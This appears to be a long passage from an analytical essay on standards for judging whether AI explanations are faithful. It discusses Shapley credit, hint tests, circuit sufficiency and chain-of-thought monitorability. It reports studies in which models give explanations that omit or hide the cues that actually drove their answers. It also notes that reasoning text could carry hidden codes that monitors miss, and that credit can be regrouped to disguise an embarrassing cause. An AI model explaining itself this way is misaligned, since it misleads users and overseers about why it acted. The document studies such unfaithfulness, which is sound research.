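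*Explainable AI* (2017), another paper that Miller co-wrote, defends omission on the grounds that listeners can usually fill in the rest from one or two causes. That works when the speaker and the listener share a good deal of background, but it is less safe with a language model. Someone who hears that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by working out the last digit will probably assume that it also carried the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues did not find a carry step.

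### How large a lead?

The standard in its simplest form picks the pathway with the highest Shapley value. This would let a difference of a thousandth decide which explanation is faithful, so it makes sense to require a lead as well:

lead = (highest credit − second-highest credit) / sum of all positive credits

A pathway dominates if its lead is at least a margin δ, which must be fixed in advance. The lead is divided by the sum of the positive credits because dividing by the total value, v(N), though simpler, can be very misleading when some components oppose the answer. Suppose two pathways add 5 and 4 points to a logit and an opposing component subtracts 8. Dividing the 1-point difference by the positive credits gives a lead of 1/9, or about 11%. Dividing it by the total, which is also 1, would give a lead of 100%, even though the two pathways are nearly equal.

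The margin should at least exceed the noise in the measurement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this noise for SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of scoring a model's input features. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. Rerunning LIME changed the ranking of features more than grouping a feature's values into ranges did. The paper does not count any effect smaller than that noise as evidence. Researchers who estimate the Shapley values of pathways by sampling could apply the same test by repeating the estimate with new samples and setting δ above the typical change.

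No reasonable margin δ would make the verdicts agree across the choices described in the previous section. The memorised fact leads by 1/2 when B and C count as separate pathways and by 0 when they count as one. For the strong and weak pathways, which add 3 and 2 points, the lead is 1/5 if the value is the logit. If the value is whether the answer wins, the lead is 0 or 1, depending on the rival's score.

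Which pathway counts as dominant also depends on the measure. Miller describes a measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern, which predicted how people shared out responsibility in a team game better than a simple counterfactual test did. It gives a cause 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Turning off B makes A decisive, and turning off A makes both B and C decisive, so N is 1 for all three and each scores 1/2. A no longer leads, although it has two-thirds of the Shapley credit.

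Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show how someone could exploit such choices. They explained one person's result from an income classifier, first using the exact age and then using one of 12 age ranges, without changing the classifier. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that rankings barely moved in its tests, and it points out that replacing an age with a typical value for its range also changes what the classifier receives. Large reversals may therefore be unusual, but a lender worried about a discrimination claim could try different groupings until it found one that made age look less important.

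The same trick would work on pathways. If an embarrassing pathway receives 0.6 of the credit and a respectable one 0.4, a developer could make the respectable one dominant by describing the embarrassing pathway as two pathways of 0.3 each.

### Leaders in real models

Research on how language models look up information in a prompt gives an idea of how often one pathway clearly dominates. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied prompts that list who loves what (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and then ask what one of them loves. It found three mechanisms: the positional mechanism uses the relevant pair's position in the list, the lexical mechanism finds the pair by the name given in the question, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself.

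To separate the mechanisms, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt with the pairs rearranged and copied part of its internal activity from that run into the run on the first prompt. They designed the prompts so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. If the second prompt asks about Ann, who is second in its list and loves pie, the positional mechanism gives jam (the second item in the first list), the lexical mechanism gives ale (Ann's item in the first list) and the reflexive mechanism gives pie.

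In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated this test on 22 open models and 29 tasks. They called the mechanism that won most often the model's "dominant mechanism". The table gives three of their results as percentages of all runs. The last column adds the percentages for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which they group as "semantic".

| Model | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Semantic |
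|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 22.4 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 47.2 |

In Qwen2.5 72B, the positional mechanism leads whether the other two mechanisms are counted separately or combined. In Llama-3.1 8B, it leads by one point when they are counted separately and trails by 16 when they are combined. The same reversal occurs in nine of the 13 models in which the positional mechanism comes first when all three are counted separately. Gemma-3 4B is close to a three-way tie. In seven of the 22 models, the leading mechanism is ahead of the runner-up by less than 5 points, and in none of the 22 does it account for half of the runs.

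These percentages count how often each mechanism wins when the three disagree, so they are not Shapley values. On an ordinary prompt, all three support the same answer and may contribute to it in different proportions. Also, in many of the runs that the leading mechanism did not win, the result fitted none of the three or the copied activity had no effect. Even so, the figures suggest that a clear leader is far from guaranteed.

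When the leading pathway has less than half the credit, an explanation that describes only that pathway leaves out most of what produced the answer, even if the lead is large. Suppose one pathway has 28% of the credit and four others have 18% each. The first leads each of the others by 10 points, but describing it alone omits 72% of the credit. A standard could instead require a dominant pathway to have a majority of the credit, but then many answers would have no dominant pathway.

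### When the leader changes

The dominant pathway can also change from one input to the next. In a small Gemma model given lists of 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the results in the middle. There, the lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it came first.

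An explanation of a single answer can name whichever pathway dominated in that case, but it misleads if a reader takes it as a description of how the model generally works. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well simple formulas could reproduce the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A formula with all three mechanisms scored 0.95 on average. One based on the older account, in which the model retrieves from one exact position, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

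That comparison understates the merit of the dominant-pathway standard. When the researchers let the positional mechanism spread to neighbouring positions, as it does in the model, it alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the question. Neither of the other mechanisms scored above 0.55 alone. Much of the older account's failure came from misdescribing the leading mechanism, and an accurate description would have captured a good deal of the behaviour.

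Dropping the lexical mechanism from the full formula lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the answer came first in its group, but from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last. An explanation can therefore safely omit a pathway for one question but need to include it for another question about the same list.

Enouen and Galhotra compared two small models with the same size and training settings. The first receives explicit position information in every layer, while the second receives it only in layers that look back over a short window of text. On one retrieval task, the lexical mechanism was the most common in both models, at 57% of runs in the first and 69% in the second, so an explanation that named only the dominant mechanism would be the same for both. But the positional mechanism's share was 18% in the first and 10% in the second, and the models behaved differently. When the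 prompt contained four labels that shared two of their four words, the first model found the value for the right label 85% of the time and the second 57%. When the task was to return several values at once, the first scored 35 and the second 81.

The positional mechanism's share cannot be the whole reason, because a third model, with a share of 19%, found the right label only 75% of the time. Still, knowing which mechanism is dominant is not enough to explain the difference between these models.

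### Declaring that nothing dominates

The obvious way to handle ties is to allow the explanation that no pathway dominated. This is better than forcing a choice, and it is probably the right answer for 36 + 59, because the sum needed both pathways. But the standard then requires nothing more of the explanation. Whenever the lead was below δ, a model could output "no single process decided this" and be perfectly faithful while giving the user almost no information.

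Reporting the lead is more informative. Saying "mainly from memory" instead of "from memory" adds one word and lets the listener know that something else contributed. For an audit, the report could give the lead as a number and state the measurement choices behind it. It could also give the lead under other reasonable groupings, so that a result like Qwen2.5 72B's, which holds under regrouping, would count for more than one like Llama-3.1 8B's. That would answer most of the objection about ties and some of the objection about manipulation.

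Adding "mainly" to an explanation would not help with a minor pathway that decides the answer on other inputs, because the word does not identify that pathway. The explanation could also name the second-largest pathway, and perhaps the third, but the standard then becomes a threshold, and someone has to decide how small a contribution must be to leave out.

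## Mentioning every pathway above a threshold

Under a threshold standard, an explanation must mention every pathway whose contribution reaches a set size, so it cannot omit a large cause just because another is larger. If income contributes 55% to a model's rejection of a loan application and the applicant's postcode contributes 45%, an explanation that mentions only income names the dominant pathway, but most people would call it misleading.

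### The case for completeness

Barez and colleagues give the standard its strongest defence. They define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another. It doesn't have to narrate every computation, because they regard an explanation as a simplified causal model of the network, and a simplified model can leave out the unimportant parts. They divide the definition into four requirements:

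- Causal relevance requires each step of the reasoning to affect the answer. If the negation of a step would lead to the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence requires the answer to come from the stated reasoning. In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, but the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. If the model copies the 32 without mentioning the hint, its stated steps are not the real reason for its answer.
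- Completeness requires the reasoning to disclose all the critical causes.
- Soundness requires the reasoning to follow proper standards, such as logic or the law.

Of the four requirements, completeness is the one that implies a threshold, though Barez and colleagues don't put a number on "critical". Soundness fits the threshold standard less well. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, because the model may itself reason badly, but they also call the four requirements jointly necessary. An accurate report of bad reasoning should presumably count as faithful, so it is better to leave soundness out of the threshold standard.

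Redundant pathways create a conflict between relevance and completeness. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model asked for √144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run a square-root procedure and match the question to similar problems. They describe a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the model's reasoning and it still answered 12. They count such steps as violations of causal relevance. But if memory and the procedure are each enough to produce the answer, removing either one changes nothing. An explanation then can't mention either under the relevance standard, but must mention both to be complete. One possible solution is to test each step with different combinations of the other steps present, as in calculating a Shapley value, rather than only with all of them in place.

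The argument for completeness is that people rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning to check a diagnosis needs to know whether the model also relied on a spurious pattern in the scans, even if that pattern was not the main cause.

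Barez and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of omission. When a model follows a hint and then invents a justification, they call the reasoning actively misleading, because it describes a decision process the model didn't use. They call an explanation "lossy, not false" when it leaves out a shortcut but the stated steps may still have contributed to the answer, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59. Such an explanation fails the completeness requirement, but they consider it useful once someone has validated it. Validation is hard because the text can be coherent even when it omits a shortcut, and only measurements inside the network can reveal the omission.

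### The hint test and its threshold

Researchers seldom have such measurements, so they usually introduce a cause themselves. In a hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

This is a threshold test. Let v be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer and 0 if it does not. The test requires a mention when

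v(prompt with hint) − v(prompt without hint) = 1

The left side is the hint's leave-one-out effect, so a hint meets the threshold only if removing it changes the answer. A hint that raises the probability of an answer from 55% to 95% may not meet this high threshold. Like other leave-one-out tests, this one can also miss hints that substitute for each other. If a prompt contains both a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key, and both point to C, the model may still answer C when researchers remove either one. Its reasoning could then omit both without failing the test.

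A hint is also part of the input, not a pathway. It can act through several pathways at once, and a model that mentions it has identified a cause without describing how the network used it. Barez and colleagues accept this limit. They say that a low rate of mentions is evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate does not show that the model mentioned every other important factor.

### How often models mention the hint

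In the best-known results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. More recent tests cover many more models, mostly open-weight ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size.

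DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition matters a good deal, as two ways of judging the same transcripts show. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any text containing certain keywords, such as "the professor said", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

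| Type of hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A professor's opinion has the highest rate under a keyword search but the second-lowest under a judge that looks for dependence, probably because models often mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Barez and colleagues want explanations to describe how factors relate, so the judge's stricter count is closer to their standard.

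The rate also depends on where the mention has to appear. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to classify 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both its thinking and its answer in 32.4%, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A researcher who reads the thinking would find a mention in about 88% of cases, and a user who sees only the answer would find one in about 33%.

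Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test. They gave 15 models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters a cue about the user's preferences, such as that the user is politically conservative. When the answer followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to it, not just a passing mention of it. They also excluded cases in which the model took a firm stance without the cue, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the cue changed the answer.

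Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also did worse when it had to infer the preference from raw messages than when it received a summary. Hint tests usually put the cue in the user's message, so their results may be too favourable for agents that read most of their information through tools.

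No comparable current rate exists for the leading closed models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review from November, no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically. Anthropic's audits keep finding unfaithful thinking, though less of it in more powerful models, while OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios. The review also notes that hint tests detect only justifications made up after the fact, so they would miss reasoning text that merely gives the model room to compute or that carries a hidden code.

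### Emphasis in proportion to effect

A yes-or-no threshold treats a pathway that barely passes the same as one that entirely determines the answer. A graded version of the standard requires the explanation to give more emphasis to pathways with larger effects.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, show why this is useful. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

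To measure this, Matton and colleagues had a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then computed two numbers for each concept. The causal effect is the average difference between the model's answers to the original question and to the altered ones:

CE = average of D(answers to an altered question ‖ answers to the original)

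D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The 90% intervals on the bias questions are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The patterns behind the scores are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which man was generally incompetent.

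| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o scored −0.34 because it never mentioned the factor that most affected its answers, but always mentioned one that had little effect. It usually said that the question was ambiguous and declined to choose, but it often picked the man asking for help when the researchers removed the information about wealth. Matton and colleagues infer that its explanation hid the influence of safety training, which teaches models to avoid such judgements about social groups.

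GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, yet its explanations almost never mentioned the men's wealth, which had three-quarters of the effect of the leading concept. Those explanations would fail under any threshold below an effect of 0.28, but they score well on correlation. Correlation also ignores how often the explanations mention the concepts overall. If three concepts had effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the explanations mentioned them 4%, 2% and 0% of the time, the score would be a perfect 1. If all the effects were equal, the correlation would be undefined. A graded score is therefore better as a supplement to a threshold than as a replacement for it.

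Because the method changes one concept at a time, it can also miss concepts that substitute for each other. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, applied the same measure to newer models and found that the score varied with the wording of the request. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the bias questions fell from 0.61 to 0.25 when the request changed from a plain one without examples to one that asked for reasoning first and judged the answer separately. With only 20 questions, the intervals overlap, so this result is only suggestive. McMillan and colleagues also warn that the measure depends on another language model, which may be inconsistent in identifying the concepts and judging the explanations.

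CC-SHAP, a measure from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, does not need a judge. It estimates a Shapley value φ for each word or word piece in the prompt, once for the answer and once for each token of the explanation. It then converts them into ratios:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

The ratios for the explanation are averages over its tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists of ratios, so it is high when the same parts of the prompt drove both the answer and the explanation. Across 11 older models and three of the tasks, the average scores were between −0.21 and 0.35, which suggests a weak match. GPT-2 had the highest average, on a task where its answers were no better than guesses.

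CC-SHAP is weak as a version of the threshold standard because it does not account for what the explanation says. A model could follow the professor's opinion and then write "I ignored the professor's opinion", and the professor's words would have shaped both the answer and the denial. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the tests they compared it with, including the hint test, measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the answer and the explanation might come from entirely different parts of the network. The tests also disagreed widely. For one Llama 2 model on one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

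### Where to put the cut

Using Shapley values of internal pathways would bring the threshold standard closer to describing the model's mechanism, but which pathways get mentioned depends on the index used to assign credit. Take the model that retrieves a fact (A) or does a two-part calculation (B and C), with the threshold set at 20% of the credit. Under the Shapley value, only A is above the threshold, so the explanation mentions the same pathway as under the dominant-pathway standard. Under the Deegan–Packel index, all three are above it.

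A threshold causes a worse problem when many pathways can substitute for one another. Suppose six pathways are each enough to produce the answer alone. They are interchangeable and their Shapley values must add up to 1, so each gets 1/6, or 16.7%, which is below the 20% threshold. An explanation that mentions no pathway would then count as faithful. In general, k such pathways get 1/k each, so none reaches 20% when there are more than five.

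Switching to the Deegan–Packel or Banzhaf index does not help. Deegan–Packel also gives each pathway 1/6, and Banzhaf gives each only 1/32, because a pathway makes a difference only when the other five are all off. The leave-one-out effect of each pathway is 0. Measuring the most each pathway adds to any set of the others does reveal them, since that value is 1 for all six. Changing the form of the threshold can also help.

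| Rule for what to mention | A, or B with C | Six equal substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% of the Shapley credit | A | None |
| At least half of the largest credit | A | All six |
| From the largest down, until 80% is covered | A and either B or C | Any five |
| The same, with ties included | A, B and C | All six |
| Adds at least 0.2 to some set of the others | A, B and C | All six |

A cumulative cut, which adds pathways until the explanation covers 80% of the credit, never leaves out most of what produced the answer. Without a rule for ties, though, it can stop at A and B, even though B is half of a calculation that does nothing without C. It can also make explanations very long. If 100 pathways each have 1% of the credit, the explanation must list at least 80 of them. A fixed cut limits the length of the explanation but not how much it omits.

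The last rule in the table is the most inclusive. It would include a backup pathway that was inactive in the original run and mattered only after researchers had ablated several others. Mentioning that pathway is useful for predicting what the model would do if part of it broke, but hard to justify in an account of how the model reached this answer.

A threshold rule must also specify whether to count pathways that oppose the answer. In the earlier example, two pathways add 5 and 4 points to a logit and a third subtracts 8. If credit is a share of the absolute values, as in CC-SHAP, the shares are 29%, 24% and 47%, so all three pass a 20% cut and the opposing pathway has the largest share. Barez and colleagues' definition seems to include that pathway, because it is causally important. A hint test would never flag it, since removing an opposing pathway doesn't change the answer.

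So far, a model could satisfy any of these rules by listing every pathway it has. An obvious remedy is to charge for each item. Let the score of an explanation that names the set S be

score(S) = (sum of φᵢ over S) − λ × |S|

Naming a pathway raises the score only if its credit exceeds λ, so the penalty acts as a fixed threshold. With λ at 0.2, naming A scores 0.47 and adding B lowers this to 0.43. With six equal substitutes, naming each one adds 0.167 in credit and subtracts 0.2 in penalty, so the best explanation is again an empty one. Replacing the sum of credits with v(S), the value when only the named pathways run, would solve that, because naming any one of the six would score 0.8. But once an explanation names one sufficient pathway, that rule penalises it for mentioning the rest, so it favours incomplete explanations.

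Keeping the threshold and checking for padding separately is probably better. Recall is the share of above-threshold pathways that the explanation mentions, and precision is the share of its mentions that are above the threshold. If three of a model's 12 pathways pass the threshold, an explanation that lists all 12 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4. Their harmonic mean, a common way to combine the two, is 0.4. An explanation that lists only two of the three scores 0.8. This approach measures over-listing without changing what counts as important, but it still needs a type of threshold that doesn't exclude the six substitutes.

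### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

The main objection to the threshold standard is that it treats omissions as errors. Zaman and Srivastava raise it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first published in December 2025. Any written account has to compress the network's computation, so it will leave out some causes. On their view, a hint test usefully measures whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a particular cause, but reasoning that omits the cause may still accurately describe part of what happened.

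Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, on three sets of reasoning questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. By the hint test, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on the same explanations. One replaces the written reasoning with three dots, and the reasoning passes if the answer changes, since the text must then have mattered. The other trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and the reasoning passes if forgetting any step changes the answer.

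Many explanations that had failed the hint test passed the two extra tests. More than 20% passed the three-dot test in many settings, and up to 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. At least half of that model's explanations passed the forgetting test in every setting, counting only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. For Gemma the pattern was reversed, with more explanations passing the three-dot test and fewer passing the forgetting test. The extra tests disagree with the hint test, as one would expect from tests of different requirements. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the extra tests concern relevance and dependence, and the hint test concerns completeness. An explanation can easily meet the requirements of relevance and dependence without being complete.

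The next experiment addresses completeness more directly. If a model omits the hint only because it has to be selective, then sampling more explanations should eventually produce one that mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava took 128 samples for each question and kept the n that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k explanations does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

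where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor's opinion, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models rose but stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and the black squares, extra samples made little difference. Two larger models followed the same pattern in part. Llama-3.3-70B improved mainly with the professor, and Qwen-3-32B, which writes long reasoning, improved with all three hints.

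These results are weaker support than they look. A model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its explanations would score about 0.81 at k = 16, but a person who reads one explanation would still miss the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were a matter of luck, the scores should rise in a similar way for every hint, which they did not. But chance mentions would also produce a nearly flat line if they were rare enough. At a rate of one in a thousand, faithful@16 is under 0.02. Their automatic judge was also inaccurate. When it reported a mention, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dot and forgetting tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. The faithful@k scores are more vulnerable to the judge's errors, because each extra sample gives it another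 chance to report a mention that isn't there.

Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates a hint's effect through the written reasoning from its other effects. They measured the probability of the hinted answer in three situations: the plain question with its original reasoning, the hinted question with that same reasoning, and the plain question with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct effect is the second probability minus the first, and the indirect effect is the third minus the first. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect exceeded the direct effect on two of the three tasks. When the hint was metadata, which gives the answer away, the direct effect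 was generally larger.

This shows that the written reasoning often influenced the answer, but it left out the hint that had shaped it. A reader who wants to know whether the model thinks for itself or defers to professors would be misled, whether the hint influenced the answer through the text or by another route.

Barez and colleagues respond briefly, accepting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk. They concede that requiring faithfulness seems to ask more of models than of people, but deny that it is too strict. They argue that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, and that people do not normally undergo training that separates what they say from what they think, as models can. The reply addresses the stakes but does not settle whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful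 or merely incomplete. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues also describe an explanation that omits a shortcut as lossy rather than false.

The disagreement matters most when several pathways are running. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that a model might use several pathways, only one of which involves the hint, and describe a different one. Their experiments can't distinguish this from a model that used a single pathway and left the hint out of its description. But the hint test counts only cases in which the model gave a different answer without the hint. The other pathways did not produce this answer without the hint, so an explanation that omits it leaves out something the answer needed. However, if an explanation omits a shortcut and the stated calculation would have given the same answer without it, the reader has lost some detail but has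 still learned of a process that was enough to produce the answer.

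## Matching any one sufficient pathway

The any-sufficient standard accepts an explanation that leaves out a shortcut, as long as the explanation describes a pathway that was enough to produce the answer alone. For the model that can either retrieve a memorised fact (A) or do a two-part calculation (B and C), the model's explanation would pass if it described either the retrieval or the calculation.

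When no single pathway is sufficient, the explanation must describe a set of pathways that together are sufficient. For 36 + 59, it must describe both the rough-size pathway and the last-digit pathway, because neither produces 95 alone. The set should also be minimal, since otherwise a model could pass by listing all its components. In the three-pathway example, only {A} and {B, C} pass.

### Active pathways and backups

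A pathway that would have produced the answer may have done nothing in the actual run. A strict version of the standard requires the described pathway to have been active and to have supported the answer, while a loose version also accepts such backup pathways.

The two versions give different results for GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three main name-copying heads, the backup heads kept the model favoring the right name. An explanation that described only the backups would pass the loose version, but it would fail the strict one if those heads were dormant until the ablation, because they would have played no part in the original answer.

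The loose version looks even worse if Ahmad and colleagues are right that many of these heads are counterweights, because an explanation could then pass by citing a component that worked against the answer. The loose version is useful for predicting what a model would do if part of it broke, but explaining how the model reached its answer requires the strict version.

### What the standard has going for it

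An explanation that meets this standard claims only that the pathway it names was enough to produce the answer, and that claim is true. Checking it doesn't require dividing credit among the pathways, which avoids much of the trouble with dominance and thresholds. Treating B and C as one pathway changes their Shapley values, but the calculation is sufficient either way. When six equal substitutes share the credit, a 20% threshold lets an explanation omit all of them, while this standard requires it to mention one.

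The standard also resembles how researchers already study circuits. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) ran GPT-2 small on phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb. They replaced the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from a run on "The key on the cabinet". The circuit passes if the model still favours a plural verb. They aimed for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's 32,491 connections and recovered at least 85% of its performance. If researchers accept so small a part of the network as an account of its behaviour, it seems odd to demand that a few sentences from the model cover more.

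### One connection from each OR

Chen and colleagues worked out that the smallest set of connections that reproduces the model's output as well as possible keeps every connection into each AND and ADDER, but only one into each OR.

This follows from how the three types respond to ablation. Removing any input of an AND or an ADDER makes the circuit a worse match for the model. An OR needs only one input, so its other connections make the circuit larger without improving the match. A search for the smallest circuit therefore drops them, and if ten pathways feed an OR, it can remove nine.

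Chen and colleagues also built these combinations into a toy transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. For the OR, the receiving unit computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x)

where x is the sum of the heads' outputs. The result is 1 when x is 1 or 2, and 0 when x is 0. A search that removes connections one at a time finds that removing one head changes nothing, so it deletes that head for good. Now x is 1, and removing the other head would bring the result down to 0, so the search keeps it. Which head survives depends on the order of the search. A method that estimates each head's effect while the other stays on finds neither, because both leave-one-out effects are 0.

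To find both heads, researchers run the reverse experiment, switching both off and then restoring one at a time. Restoring either one raises the result from 0 to 1. This tests whether a connection is sufficient, whereas removing a connection tests whether it is necessary. The reverse experiment misses the inputs of an AND, because restoring only one of them leaves the result unchanged, so Chen and colleagues use both experiments.

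They regard the missing OR connections as a defect because a circuit without them omits some of the model's mechanisms. This weakens the argument from circuit practice. Researchers accept one sufficient route as a faithful circuit, but many also ask whether the circuit is complete.

### Testing sufficiency

To test an explanation, researchers can keep only the set S of pathways that it describes, ablate the rest and check the answer. With the yes-or-no value, the explanation passes if

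v(S) = 1, and v(S without i) = 0 for every i in S

The second condition removes members one at a time, which can miss padding if the value function is not monotone. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its units are 1, and whose output always equals the input x₂. One unit copies x₂ and two others each copy x₁. Together, these three units give the right output because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal, but the unit that copies x₂ is sufficient alone. The paper proves that removing parts one by one does reach a minimal sufficient set if adding parts never breaks a working circuit.

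Hanna and colleagues use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no test:

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the whole model's performance on the original prompt, b′ is its performance on the altered prompt, and m is the circuit's performance. The two tests can disagree. The strong and weak pathways add 3 and 2 points to an answer whose rival scores 1. If performance is measured by the answer's lead over its rival, it is 4 with both pathways and −1 with neither. The strong pathway alone gives a lead of 2, for a score of 0.6, and the weak one gives a lead of 1, for a score of 0.4. Either pathway alone would produce the answer, but neither comes close to recovering 85% of the performance. The yes-or-no test fits the claim "this was enough" better, because that claim is about which answer the model gives, not the size of the lead.

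Testing whether one pathway is sufficient by ablating everything else also removes any pathway that opposed the answer. Suppose two pathways add 5 and 4 points to the answer's score, a third subtracts 8, and the rival answer scores 0. Either supporting pathway is enough to produce the answer when it runs alone, but neither is enough by itself when the opposing pathway also runs. A fairer test leaves the opposing pathway on, and the explanation must then describe both supporting pathways.

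The result also depends on what replaces the ablated activity. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small image classifiers by replacing the rest of the network's activity with zeros or averages. When they tested these circuits with a continuous range of replacements, only 33% to 63% stayed close to the full network across the whole range, depending on the dataset and method.

For the strict version, researchers also need to know what the pathway was doing before they ablated anything. The leave-one-out effect can't show this, because it is 0 for both an active substitute and a dormant backup. Researchers could instead repeat the test with the described components held at their outputs from the normal run, much as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. A dormant backup would then add nothing and fail, a counterweight would push the wrong way and fail, and an active substitute would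 pass.

### Why a Shapley value cannot certify sufficiency

As the beetle example showed, a high Shapley value does not mean that a cause was sufficient. A pathway is sufficient if it produces the answer on its own, whereas its Shapley value averages its contribution over many sets of pathways.

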